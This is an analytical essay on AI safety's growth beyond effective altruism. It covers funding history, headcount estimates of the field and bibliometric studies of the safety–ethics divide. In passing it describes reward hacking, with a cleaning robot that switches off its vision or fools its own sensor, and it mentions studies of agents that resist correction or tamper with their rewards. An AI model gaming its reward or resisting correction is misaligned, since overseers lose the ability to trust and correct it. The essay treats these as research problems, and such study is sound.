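# AI Safety's Growth Beyond Effective Altruism, and Whether the Movement Still Adds Something Distinctive

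## Effective altruism and the beginnings of AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that began around 2009, whose members use evidence and reasoning to find what helps others most and do it. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control and dangerous misuse. In the mid-2010s, most organisations devoted to AI safety had links to effective altruism. Governments, universities and AI companies have since hired their own safety staff, many of whom have no tie to the movement. It is hard to tell how far the two have separated, and whether effective altruists still give AI safety something it would otherwise lack, partly because both terms cover several things.

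A group that included the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord came up with the name "effective altruism", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What's Effective Altruism?* (2023). The movement spread during the 2010s through universities, philanthropy and online communities, and its main causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare, according to Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026). *What is effective altruism?*, an introduction from Giving What We Can, a group that promotes charitable pledges, takes its definition from MacAskill's *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). That definition combines the intellectual project of working out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources and the practical project of acting on the results. It tentatively takes "good" to mean everyone's welfare, counted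 impartially. Many people use this reasoning without joining the movement.

"AI safety" is also a loosely defined term. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that it should cover all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The paper also documents that people in the field often use the term only for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Under the broad definition, effective altruists probably never made up most of the field, since researchers on fairness and accountability built their own community. Whether AI safety has separated from effective altruism is therefore a meaningful question only under the narrower definition.

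### How effective altruists choose problems

Cause prioritisation means comparing problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness to decide where extra effort does most good. Neglectedness is how little work a problem receives relative to its importance. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours turns this into a formula in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. The good that an extra dollar does is the product of three terms:

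- scale: the good done by solving the whole problem
- tractability: the share of the problem solved for a given percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness: the percentage by which one more dollar increases the resources

The third term has a large effect on the result. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on ending factory farming. An extra $1 million therefore raises spending on factory farming by at least 1% and spending on global health by about 0.0003%. If doubling the spending on either problem would solve the same fraction of it, the extra $1 million would solve at least 3,000 times as large a fraction of factory farming as of global health. Global health would then be the better use of the money only if it were more than 3,000 times as big a problem.

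This assumes diminishing returns, because the first people to work on a problem take the easiest opportunities. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the rule of thumb that ten times the resources make further progress roughly ten times harder. The organisation concedes that a problem can lack money because nobody knows how to solve it. Low spending is therefore a good sign only where others stay away for bad reasons. One such reason is that they place little value on the people who would benefit, and 80,000 Hours gives future generations as an example.

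Longtermism is, in MacAskill's definition, the view that positively influencing the long-term future is "a key moral priority of our time" (quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research*, 2022). Longtermists see existential risks (risks of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) as far larger in scale than other problems, because everyone who might have lived afterwards would also lose out.

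AI risk scored high on the formula's measure of neglectedness. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that organisations working explicitly on existential risk from AI spent $1.75 million in 2014, so an extra million would have raised the total by 57%. Doubts about tractability held back even sympathetic people. In May 2016, Holden Karnofsky's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explained why Open Philanthropy, the large EA-linked funder renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025, would make the subject a priority. He saw at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, would arrive within 20 years. He had long thought the risk important and neglected, but had doubted that anyone could do useful work on a technology so far off until conversations about specific technical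 problems changed his mind.

Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument requires a willingness to work with expected values and to bet on unlikely outcomes with very high stakes. Most funders and scientists do not choose their work that way, which partly explains why effective altruists took up the subject early, when others regarded it as science fiction. Longtermism also helped, though a reader who took the 10% estimate seriously could have worried about AI for the sake of people already alive.

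### The first writers and institutes

Worry about the dangers of AI is decades older than effective altruism. The mathematician Norbert Wiener published on the moral problems of automation in 1960. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any human designs a still cleverer one, and so on. Good thought such a machine would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it remained docile. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) traces the history from these speculations, through the writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 warning of physical extinction, to the first people who worked on the subject professionally.

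Eliezer Yudkowsky and two co-founders set up the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build a friendly, self-improving AI. The institute later turned to studying the dangers of AI and eventually became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. A year later, Robin Hanson started the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky's posts became the basis for LessWrong, the website around which the rationalist community formed. The wiki *Timeline of AI safety* associates the period from 2000 to 2012 with transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome human limits, and dates stronger links with effective altruism to 2013. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives a hostile account of the same history. It follows the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres in grouping transhumanism,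 rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism into a single bundle, which they connect to eugenics.

Both of AI safety's founding institutes are older than the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists joined a tiny existing field and helped it grow.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, during a run of deep learning successes, and Burden and colleagues credit both with drawing in talent and money. The change was fast enough to surprise observers. In a December 2016 blog post, *The AI Safety Landscape*, Peter (2016) recalled Yudkowsky complaining two and a half years earlier that virtually nobody outside MIRI worked on existential risk from AI. At that year's EA Global conference, Peter could hardly tell a MIRI talk from one by a speaker with mainstream AI affiliations.

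Computer scientists were involved in much of what happened in between. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) treats a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 as the landmark. An open letter that year on making AI robust and beneficial drew 8,600 signatures. Stuart Russell, author of a standard AI textbook, started the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, with Open Philanthropy among its backers. A meeting at Asilomar in January 2017 produced principles that several thousand AI researchers signed. By AI Impacts' count, spending reached about $6.6 million in 2016 across more than 50 organisations, though the largest research group was still MIRI, with seven research fellows.

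That count covers people who said they were working on AI safety and leaves out computer scientists who studied verification or control for other reasons, because their relevance was hard to judge. This makes the field look more like the community that coined its name. Even so, the count was small. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) still called AI safety a nascent field, with regular workshops at the large machine-learning meetings but no independent conference.

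### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The link to those meetings was a June 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) dealt with accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. It illustrated five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the faster route (negative side effects). If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision (reward hacking). It cannot ask the staff about every object it picks up, so it has to learn from rare checks which things to throw away (scalable oversight). It should try out mopping strategies without putting a wet mop into an electrical socket (safe exploration). Habits it learned in the office may be dangerous on a factory floor (distributional shift).

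Amodei and colleagues stressed that none of these problems requires a superintelligence. They thought extreme scenarios could make the discussion speculative and imprecise. They described MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute as part of a "futurist community" whose work was more philosophical and had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning. The problems they proposed were ready for experiments, and solutions would be useful whether the risk was near or remote, so researchers could work on them without taking a view on the long-term future.

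*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) drew on both mainstream machine learning and the circles around Bostrom and Yudkowsky. It could use a large machine-learning literature on safe exploration and distributional shift, and econometrics as well for the latter. It had much less to draw on for side effects and reward hacking, where it cited work from Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's circles, including an informal 2012 text on "reduced impact" by Stuart Armstrong. It also cited engineers with no connection to either circle who had formally verified the US federal aircraft collision avoidance system. The acknowledgements thank Ord and Karnofsky alongside leading machine-learning researchers such as Ian Goodfellow and Jeff Dean. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the paper as the step that turned philosophical concerns into a technical agenda, and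 in the same passage calls EA's influence on the field heavy.

### Four kinds of EA ties

Whether the field is "still EA" depends on what counts as a tie to EA. A person might call themselves an effective altruist, have entered the field through EA networks, be paid by an EA-linked funder, or reason from EA ideas.

Suppose a researcher named Lena did a doctorate in machine learning and became interested in reward hacking when a robot in her laboratory learned to fool its own sensor. She got her job through her supervisor, does not call herself an effective altruist, and has never compared causes by neglectedness. Her salary comes from a Coefficient Giving grant to her university. A survey that asks researchers how they describe themselves or how they entered the field would count Lena outside EA, but a study of funding would count her inside. If enough researchers are like her, the same field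 is mostly EA by funding and hardly EA at all by self-description.

Association with effective altruism does not always imply identifying with it or accepting its principles. Scribner notes that Time magazine found deep EA ties among the early staff and funders of the AI company Anthropic, but that neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist. In the discussion under Tom Barnes's 2023 forum post *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, David Manheim remarked that many "EA" safety people do not accept cause neutrality, the readiness to switch to whichever problem turns out most pressing. He said they are simply worried about a threat they think is close.

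The ties also change at different speeds. People can drop a label overnight, and the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, EA's best-known donor, gave them a reason to. So did a US Defense Department post in September 2026 that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". Dropping the label doesn't change who funds or employs them. A researcher who entered the field through an EA group in 2015 will always have that tie, so the share of such people can stay high for years after newcomers start arriving by other routes. Shared reasoning is the hardest tie to observe, because a civil servant may ask which risks nobody else is covering without having heard of EA, which turned that question into a method.

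### What would count as a distinctive contribution

A distinctive contribution is useful thinking or work that the field would lack, or would get much later, without effective altruists. This is a counterfactual that nobody can observe, and none of the four ties measures it directly. The contribution would be small if effective altruists held half the jobs in AI safety but equally able people would otherwise have filled them, and large if they held one job in fifty but used their position to raise a problem that everyone else would have missed for ten years. 80,000 Hours gives people the same test for choosing a career, asking how likely it is that someone else will do the work if they don't.

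The ideas behind AI safety would have existed without effective altruists. Wiener and Good had raised them earlier, and the legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks of artificial general intelligence at length in a 2004 book. MIRI later judged his analysis to be independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. But Posner did not found a field, and published ideas can go unused for a long time. In early 2016, Karnofsky's staff spoke to 25 AI and machine-learning researchers, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior people at private laboratories. Most had not spent significant time on the question, and Karnofsky thought their discipline gave them little incentive to.

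He also stated the best case against his own plan, which was that well-funded laboratories were already showing interest and might end up pursuing every relevant angle, making his grants superfluous. He worried, too, that his closest advisers and the EA community formed an echo chamber. Given how fast deep learning was improving, some safety research would surely have appeared at the laboratories eventually. Effective altruists probably made the field grow sooner, though nobody knows by how many years, and some of the credit belongs to the rationalists and transhumanists who preceded them.

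Effective altruists' early contributions to AI safety don't show that they still add anything now. Their own arithmetic implies that additional funding makes less difference as the field grows, since an extra million would have raised spending by 57% in 2014 but only 15% in 2016. By September 2023, Manheim thought it "incredibly hard to argue" that AI safety would stay neglected, with governments hiring and people from many disciplines joining in. But a large field can still contain neglected problems, and a movement that trains people to look for them might keep finding some.

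### Growing together or growing apart

Barnes's post described how effective altruism, AI safety, global health and animal welfare had overlapped until about 2022, and how this had changed as AI safety grew. He wrote that effective altruists could keep enlarging the AI safety field, or effective altruism and AI safety could become distinct. He preferred that each expand into new areas, AI safety into the wider machine-learning world and effective altruism into other causes and the general question of how to do good. AI safety would then have the same relationship to effective altruism that global health already has. One commenter illustrated that relationship by noting that effective altruists spent about $400 million on global health in 2021, under 1% of the nearly $70 billion in development assistance for health that year.

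Barnes called all this rough speculation, and another commenter asked what the diagrams were based on besides intuition. The arguments in the thread are better than the diagrams. One participant quoted at length from MacAskill, who wanted AI safety to have its own movement, mainly for EA's sake. He feared that AI safety would end up "eating EA" and that local groups would count new safety researchers because they are easier to count than people who had thought for themselves. David Nash argued that AI safety suffered too. At an EA conference in London, he had met someone who finished an AI safety fellowship before learning that such events covered the subject. Geoffrey Miller wanted more overlap between EA and AI safety. He pointed out that hardly anyone had written about what advanced AI would mean for animals, and that effective altruists who had worked on animal welfare were well placed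 to do so.

Michael Plant compared effective altruism (EA) to a university, where people learn what their options are and leave once they have found their path. He expected AI safety to form an ecosystem in which nobody needs to take part in EA. He did not think this would make EA irrelevant, because new people would keep arriving, as they do at a university. On this view, a falling share of effective altruists among safety researchers would be a sign of success. The comparison assumes that newcomers will still come to EA first, when they could go straight to a machine-learning department or a safety fellowship, and that EA teaches them something those places do not.

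## Headcounts of the field

Counting the people who work on AI safety is the most direct way to see how far the field has outgrown its founders. Stephen McAleese, who posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, estimated in 2022 that the field had about 400 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a measure that counts part-time work as a fraction of a full-time job. In September 2025, his *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the figure at about 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy.

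McAleese found organisations with web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and visited their websites. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and each organisation's research output, and he describes the final numbers as intuitive guesses. His corrected tables list 604 technical FTEs at organisations that are still active and 489 non-technical FTEs, or 1,093 in all. The largest employer is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 75 FTEs. By comparison, MIRI had seven research fellows in 2016.

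### The growth rate

The field grew from 400 to 1,100 people over the three years, or about 40% a year. But the curve McAleese fitted to the number of technical staff rises by only 21% a year.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Yearly growth between the two counts | Yearly growth in McAleese's fitted models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% | 21% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% | about 30% |
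| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% | none given |

Much of the gap disappears once technical staff are separated from the rest, because non-technical work grew much faster. (The 30% for non-technical work is a loose figure in any case. It comes from a straight line, which adds the same number of people every year and so has no constant percentage rate.)

The remaining difference, between 26% and 21%, comes from how McAleese reconstructed the past. To fit the curve, he took the 2025 list and assumed that every organisation had always been its current size, without using his 2022 count. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. Under this rule, the field can grow only when somebody starts a new organisation. Applying the rule to his table gives 386 technical FTEs in 2022, compared with the 300 he counted at the time. Organisations founded since then add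 243 and three closures subtract 25, bringing the total to 604, which is growth of only 16% a year since 2022.

Readers on LessWrong noticed the problem. One who had been around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing this research, while the model has about 50 for that year. McAleese agreed that 50 was too high. Starting from 30 would raise the average growth rate between 2015 and 2025 from 28% to 35% a year. His 2022 model was more realistic in this respect, because in it each organisation began with one person and added staff steadily, but it predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% too few.

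Another reader thought the 2025 points looked like the top of an S-curve, with growth levelling off. McAleese replied that the year was only three-quarters over, so his list was missing organisations that would start later that year.

Comparing the two counts directly avoids having to reconstruct past headcounts, but they include different sets of organisations and researchers. The 2022 table listed about 20 technical organisations and had a catch-all row for some 80 independent and academic researchers. The 2025 table lists 39 technical organisations that already existed in 2022 and has no catch-all row. Some of the apparent growth therefore comes from better searching, though omitting that row also hides some real growth.

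The non-technical figures are even less reliable. The 2022 count was meant to cover research on existential risk and exclude problems such as bias, but the 2025 table includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work mostly on AI's present effects on society, and campaign groups such as Pause AI. One commenter on the 2022 count thought the true non-technical number was about 55, which would make the growth since then even steeper. The 71% figure therefore depends heavily on which organizations one counts.

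*AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post from inside the training programme MATS, puts growth in "deployed research talent" at 25% a year. This gives some outside support for a similar growth rate on the technical side, but it is not fully independent, since Ryan Kidd of MATS gave McAleese data on organisations. For governance, McAleese points to Google Scholar, where 45 researchers used the tag "AI governance" in 2022 and more than 300 did in 2025. Researchers choose their own tags, so some may have relabelled existing work.

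AI companies have grown faster. *AI safety undervalues founders* estimates that the leading ones grow by a factor of two to three each year. Safety researchers could therefore double in number and still become a smaller share of the people working on AI. The argument that the field is no longer neglected is much stronger when based on the absolute number of safety researchers than on their number relative to the people building the systems.

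### Who counts as an AI safety worker

Ben Plaut, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, raised the main objection in a comment under the post. He argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations rather than people working on AI safety. Many academics do relevant work, some full-time, without calling it AI safety or belonging to an organisation that does. Some employees of safety organisations work on other things, but Plaut thought the count had probably missed more people than it wrongly included.

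He also said the list left out many Chinese groups, including at least one with "AI safety" in its name, and American university initiatives on "responsible AI" that might belong on it. The list gave his own centre 10 technical FTEs, but he would have said 18.

McAleese accepted most of this. He said that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field, and that his count would miss a researcher who divides her time between ordinary evaluation of language models and new alignment methods. He considered adding an "other" category and asked for the names of missing organisations.

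Including broad institutes can also lead to overcounts. The table lists 25 FTEs for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge. Someone who works there commented that perhaps a quarter of its research concerns the governance of transformative AI, with the rest ranging across ethics and the humanities, and that he expected the same of the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that he had guessed what fraction of each institute worked on safety and might have guessed too high, but the table still lists 25. Cutting that figure to a quarter would remove about 19 FTEs, so it would take many such corrections to offset even a moderate undercount elsewhere.

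The technical table originally listed Apart Research, which runs research sprints and fellowships, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other. A reader asked if one row was for core staff and the other for volunteers. McAleese replied that it was a mistake, and the corrected table has a single row with 30. The technical total fell from 645 to 629, or 604 without the organisations that have closed. The error barely affects the total, but it shows that the figures for individual organisations are rough.

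The figures for AI companies are probably the least accurate. The tables list 40 FTEs at Anthropic, none of them in policy work, 40 at Google DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI. McAleese estimated these numbers from published research agendas and papers, and acknowledged that they might be too low because the companies were growing quickly and many of their staff spend only some of their time on safety.

Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that McAleese's count was too low. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is over three times the 105 McAleese counted at the same companies, and using her number instead of his would raise the total for the whole field from 1,093 to about 1,360.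 But as Mentat points out, the column doesn't define "safety", which could mean alignment research, policy work or content moderation. The counts were also made six months apart, so hiring may explain some of the difference.

### Other estimates

Nobody seems to have published a careful count for 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a spring review of hiring in the field, lists a reliable headcount among the things somebody ought to publish and treats an estimate from 2023 as the latest good one.

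*How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) raised the estimate that 80,000 Hours used from 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs) to 400. The earlier estimate was very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,500. Hilton counted only people working directly on the problem, as he explained to a reader of *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* who was surprised that the number was so small. He excluded people who were still training for such work, and even the time he had spent writing about the problem himself. McAleese's 2025 technical table is less strict. It includes 20 FTEs at MATS and 18 at Constellation, which runs a shared workspace and fellowships.

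More recent figures are higher and vaguer. A commenter on *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* estimated the field at around 2,000 people. *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, a personal web page, repeats an estimate of "a few thousand people" focused on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence.

80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that the field grew from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. The second number comes from McAleese, so it doesn't independently support his estimate. The article also reports that BlueDot Impact, which has run introductory courses since 2021, has nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time AI safety roles. If the field had only the 1,100 FTEs that McAleese estimates, about nine in ten of them would have to be BlueDot alumni, which is very hard to believe. Either the field is a good deal larger, or 80,000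 Hours counts many jobs as safety roles that McAleese leaves out, and probably both are true.

One LessWrong commenter observed that McAleese's figures for past years go up every time he revises his data, as if he keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years. If that pattern continues, the commenter estimated, the current technical count is too low by 50% to 100%, and the true figure is between about 900 and 1,200. McAleese called this a good observation, but attributed the revisions to a longer list of organisations and the new assumption about their past size. The new assumption explains part of the pattern, but the longer list is what the commenter was describing.

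I trust these counts on the direction and rough speed of growth. They show technical staff about doubling between 2022 and 2025, and they would need large errors, all in the same direction, for the true number to have stayed flat. The size of the field is much less certain, and 1,100 is better read as a low estimate than a central one.

### Sorting the list by EA ties

Government bodies are the easiest entries to classify. In McAleese's tables, the UK institute has 50 technical and 25 non-technical FTEs, the European AI Office has 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. Together they account for 135 of the 1,093 FTEs, or about 12%. Two Chinese bodies with 15 FTEs between them might also belong in this group, which would raise its share to about 14%.

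A few organizations on the list have fairly clear origins in the effective altruism movement: Open Philanthropy (15 FTEs), Forethought (8), Rethink Priorities (5) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (5). Together they have 33 FTEs, or 3% of the list's total.

Deciding which other organisations count as EA is guesswork. Anthropic (40) had EA funders and early staff, but its chief executive and president do not call themselves effective altruists. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (10) received money from Open Philanthropy, but its founder came from mainstream computer science. GovAI (40), which studies AI governance, began inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which predates effective altruism. MATS (20) started as a part-time project of Stanford students, according to 80,000 Hours, and Apollo Research (19), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, came out of MATS. Counting all five as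 EA organisations raises the share from 3% to 15%. Nearly three-quarters of the listed FTEs would still be in neither the government nor the EA group, including those at most of the professors' research groups and start-ups.

Better research into each organisation's history would settle some of these cases, but it would still only show the founders' ties to EA, and those of the staff may be quite different. A civil servant at the UK institute may have found the job through an EA group, and an engineer at Anthropic may have answered an advertisement. Lena, the robotics researcher with a Coefficient Giving grant, would be counted in McAleese's table as a fraction of a university laboratory, if at all.

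The gaps in the list also probably inflate the EA share. McAleese looked for organisations that say they work on AI safety, with help from MATS and corrections from readers of two forums popular with effective altruists and rationalists. He was most likely to miss academics who don't call their work AI safety, staff of Chinese institutes, and company employees who work on safety part of the time. Most of these people probably have weaker EA ties than those he found. If the field is one and a half to two times as large as the list, and everyone missing works outside EA-founded organisations, the generous estimate of 15% for the EA share falls to between 7% and 10%.

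## University labs and the publication record

Counts of staff at safety organisations miss academics who do relevant work elsewhere, as Plaut complained. Conference papers give some idea of how many there are. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller found 1,233 people who published at least two papers on AI safety, and none that touched on AI ethics, at twelve large conferences between 2020 and 2025. That is about twice the 600 technical FTEs in McAleese's 2025 count. The two numbers measure different things, because some of these people work at companies, many spend only part of their time on safety, and Roytburg and Miller define safety broadly. But they suggest that a lot of safety research comes from people outside safety organisations.

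### How safety research reached universities

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) began in August 2016 with a grant of $5,555,550 over five years from Open Philanthropy. Stuart Russell's seven collaborators were six computer scientists, from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan, and the psychologist Tom Griffiths. Open Philanthropy explained the grant in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. Russell had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, but he had already committed most of it or soon would. He had also applied for roughly $7 million to $10 million from a very competitive National Science Foundation programme. He did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new money, and Open Philanthropy knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon.

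This is unusually good evidence about what would have happened without EA money. CHAI would probably have started later, or not at all if the government application failed. However, the evidence comes from the funder, which had an incentive to believe its grant was decisive. Open Philanthropy also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would make safety an accepted part of mainstream machine learning.

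CHAI now looks much like other university research centres. Its faculty includes Emma Pierson, a computer scientist who studies inequality and health care (CHAI, *Our People*). A few of the staff have ties to organisations concerned with existential risk. Andrew Critch, a research scientist, used to be a fellow at MIRI, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative employs Russell's assistant. CHAI's *Progress Report* (Russell, 2023) describes the centre as embedded in Berkeley's general AI lab, with support from independent donors. The centre invited about 250 people to its June 2026 workshop. The call for posters covered AI ethics and the formal verification of software as well as "provably beneficial AI", Russell's own programme (CHAI, *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop*, 2026).

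Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded the Montreal institute Mila and shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, took longer to take AI safety seriously. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $2.4 million over four years for safety research in Montreal, with $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators and $800,000 for Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. It gave Mila a further $2 million over two years. In the forum thread *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter remembered Bengio as dismissive of the subject three years earlier and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another gave much of the credit to David Krueger, a graduate student who ran safety meetups at Mila. Krueger also worked with 80,000 Hours, so Bengio's group had a personal tie to effective altruism as well as a financial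 one.

Bengio himself gives a later date. He told Fortune (2026) that he began to understand the possibility of catastrophic risk roughly three years earlier, around the release of ChatGPT. When he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, he explained that progress had accelerated unexpectedly and that he probably would not have signed a year before (Mila, *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*). That year he decided to devote the rest of his career to the problem (LawZero, *Yoshua Bengio*). In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit laboratory, with about $30 million (Axios, *AI pioneer Bengio launches $30M nonprofit to rethink safety*, 2025).

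The EA-linked grant came about six years before Bengio turned to catastrophic risk, and he says the speed of AI progress changed his mind. Krueger's meetups may still have made him quicker to react. The two scientists who shared his Turing Award reacted differently from each other, so comparing him with them doesn't settle the question. Geoffrey Hinton became alarmed at about the same time, while Yann LeCun watched the same progress and, Fortune reports, does not think today's systems pose catastrophic risks.

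Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, runs a third kind of lab. He was already in the field when he set up his group at Berkeley, and Open Philanthropy gave it about $2.6 million over three years to buy computing power. Other academics have come to safety and mention no EA-linked grant. Bálint Gyevnár, who trained in informatics at Edinburgh, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, reviewed the field in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They acknowledge funding from Schmidt Sciences and UK research councils. They wrote the review partly on behalf of researchers who work on safe AI but do not share the assumptions of effective altruism, longtermism or rationalism.

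### What counts as a safety paper

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh treat AI safety as a branch of technological safety, like the safety of aircraft or medicines. In November 2023 they searched two large databases for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added others by following citations from 11 influential papers. They narrowed nearly 2,800 candidates to 383 that focused on AI, cited the need for safe algorithms as a motive and offered lessons beyond a single application.

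Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that performs badly because some of its training labels are wrong. The smallest dealt with "undesirable behavior", which includes agents that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards. The few papers directly about existential risk are in this group. They conclude that the literature contradicts the popular association of AI safety with human extinction.

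The review's search made that result likely. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so a search for it will find many papers on noisy data. The search also left out most preprints, as well as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people worried about extinction do much of their writing. The review acknowledges these gaps. It shows that a large engineering literature fits a broad definition of safety, but it can't show how much attention the field as a whole gives to existential risk.

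Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro made nearly the opposite choice in *Whose Safety?*. They counted a paper as safety research only if it was about aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They put work on noisy data in a separate class for reliability. They object to this narrow definition but used it because it resembles the one in AI companies' safety frameworks, which determine the risks that companies must act on.

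Roytburg and Miller's definition is closer to the broad one, since it includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 papers from Roytburg and Miller's study in their own collection and compared the labels. They agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, they labeled only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. The choice of definition alone can therefore change published figures for the size of academic safety research by a factor of three or four.

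### The division between safety and ethics

Research on AI ethics deals mainly with harms existing systems do to people, such as discrimination, invasion of privacy and decisions that nobody can appeal. Roytburg and Miller identify two arguments that keep it separate from safety research. Many ethicists think speculation about extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting, a dispute about priorities that is sharpest over longtermism. Some engineers reply that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. This disagreement about method could persist even if everybody agreed on priorities.

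To measure the separation, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 conference papers and kept those containing at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They labelled a paper "pure safety" or "pure ethics" if all its keywords came from one list and "mixed" otherwise, and labelled authors according to their papers. Finally, they drew a network linking people who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper, so the network included 4,564 authors.

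In this network, 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations that involved a safety researcher and 68.2% for those that involved an ethics researcher. These percentages imply that of every 100 collaborations, about 47 were between safety researchers, 36 were between ethics researchers and 17 paired one of each. If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about 49 would have been mixed pairs, nearly three times as many.

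But 51% of the 4,564 regular authors are "mixed", meaning they used vocabulary from both lists, which is hard to reconcile with two sealed communities. The three percentages are exactly consistent if every author in the calculation belongs to one side or the other, so the calculation seems either to exclude the mixed authors or to assign them to the side they lean towards.

To identify the people who connect the two fields, Roytburg and Miller also found the shortest chain of co-authors between each pair of safety and ethics researchers. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, appeared in 58% of these chains, and the top 5% appeared in 88%. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers and would collapse without them.

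The paper's own control tests weaken this conclusion. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled at random on the same network, the top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains. Most of the concentration therefore arises because a few people in any research community co-author papers with many others. Better evidence of a gap is that only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels.

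Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied what AI ethics and AI safety papers write about each other's fields. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it discussed the other field's positions and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. It scored 95.4% of the papers low on both, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. Only 59 papers scored high on both. Another 32 attacked the other field's view of the problem, and ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to do so.

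Sixty percent of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never mention the other field. This disengagement is striking, but it isn't necessarily a snub, since a paper on noisy images has no particular reason to discuss labour conditions. Papers that do connect the two fields often discuss whose values an AI system should follow. None of these 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness to attack, the subject of a fifth of the disengaged papers.

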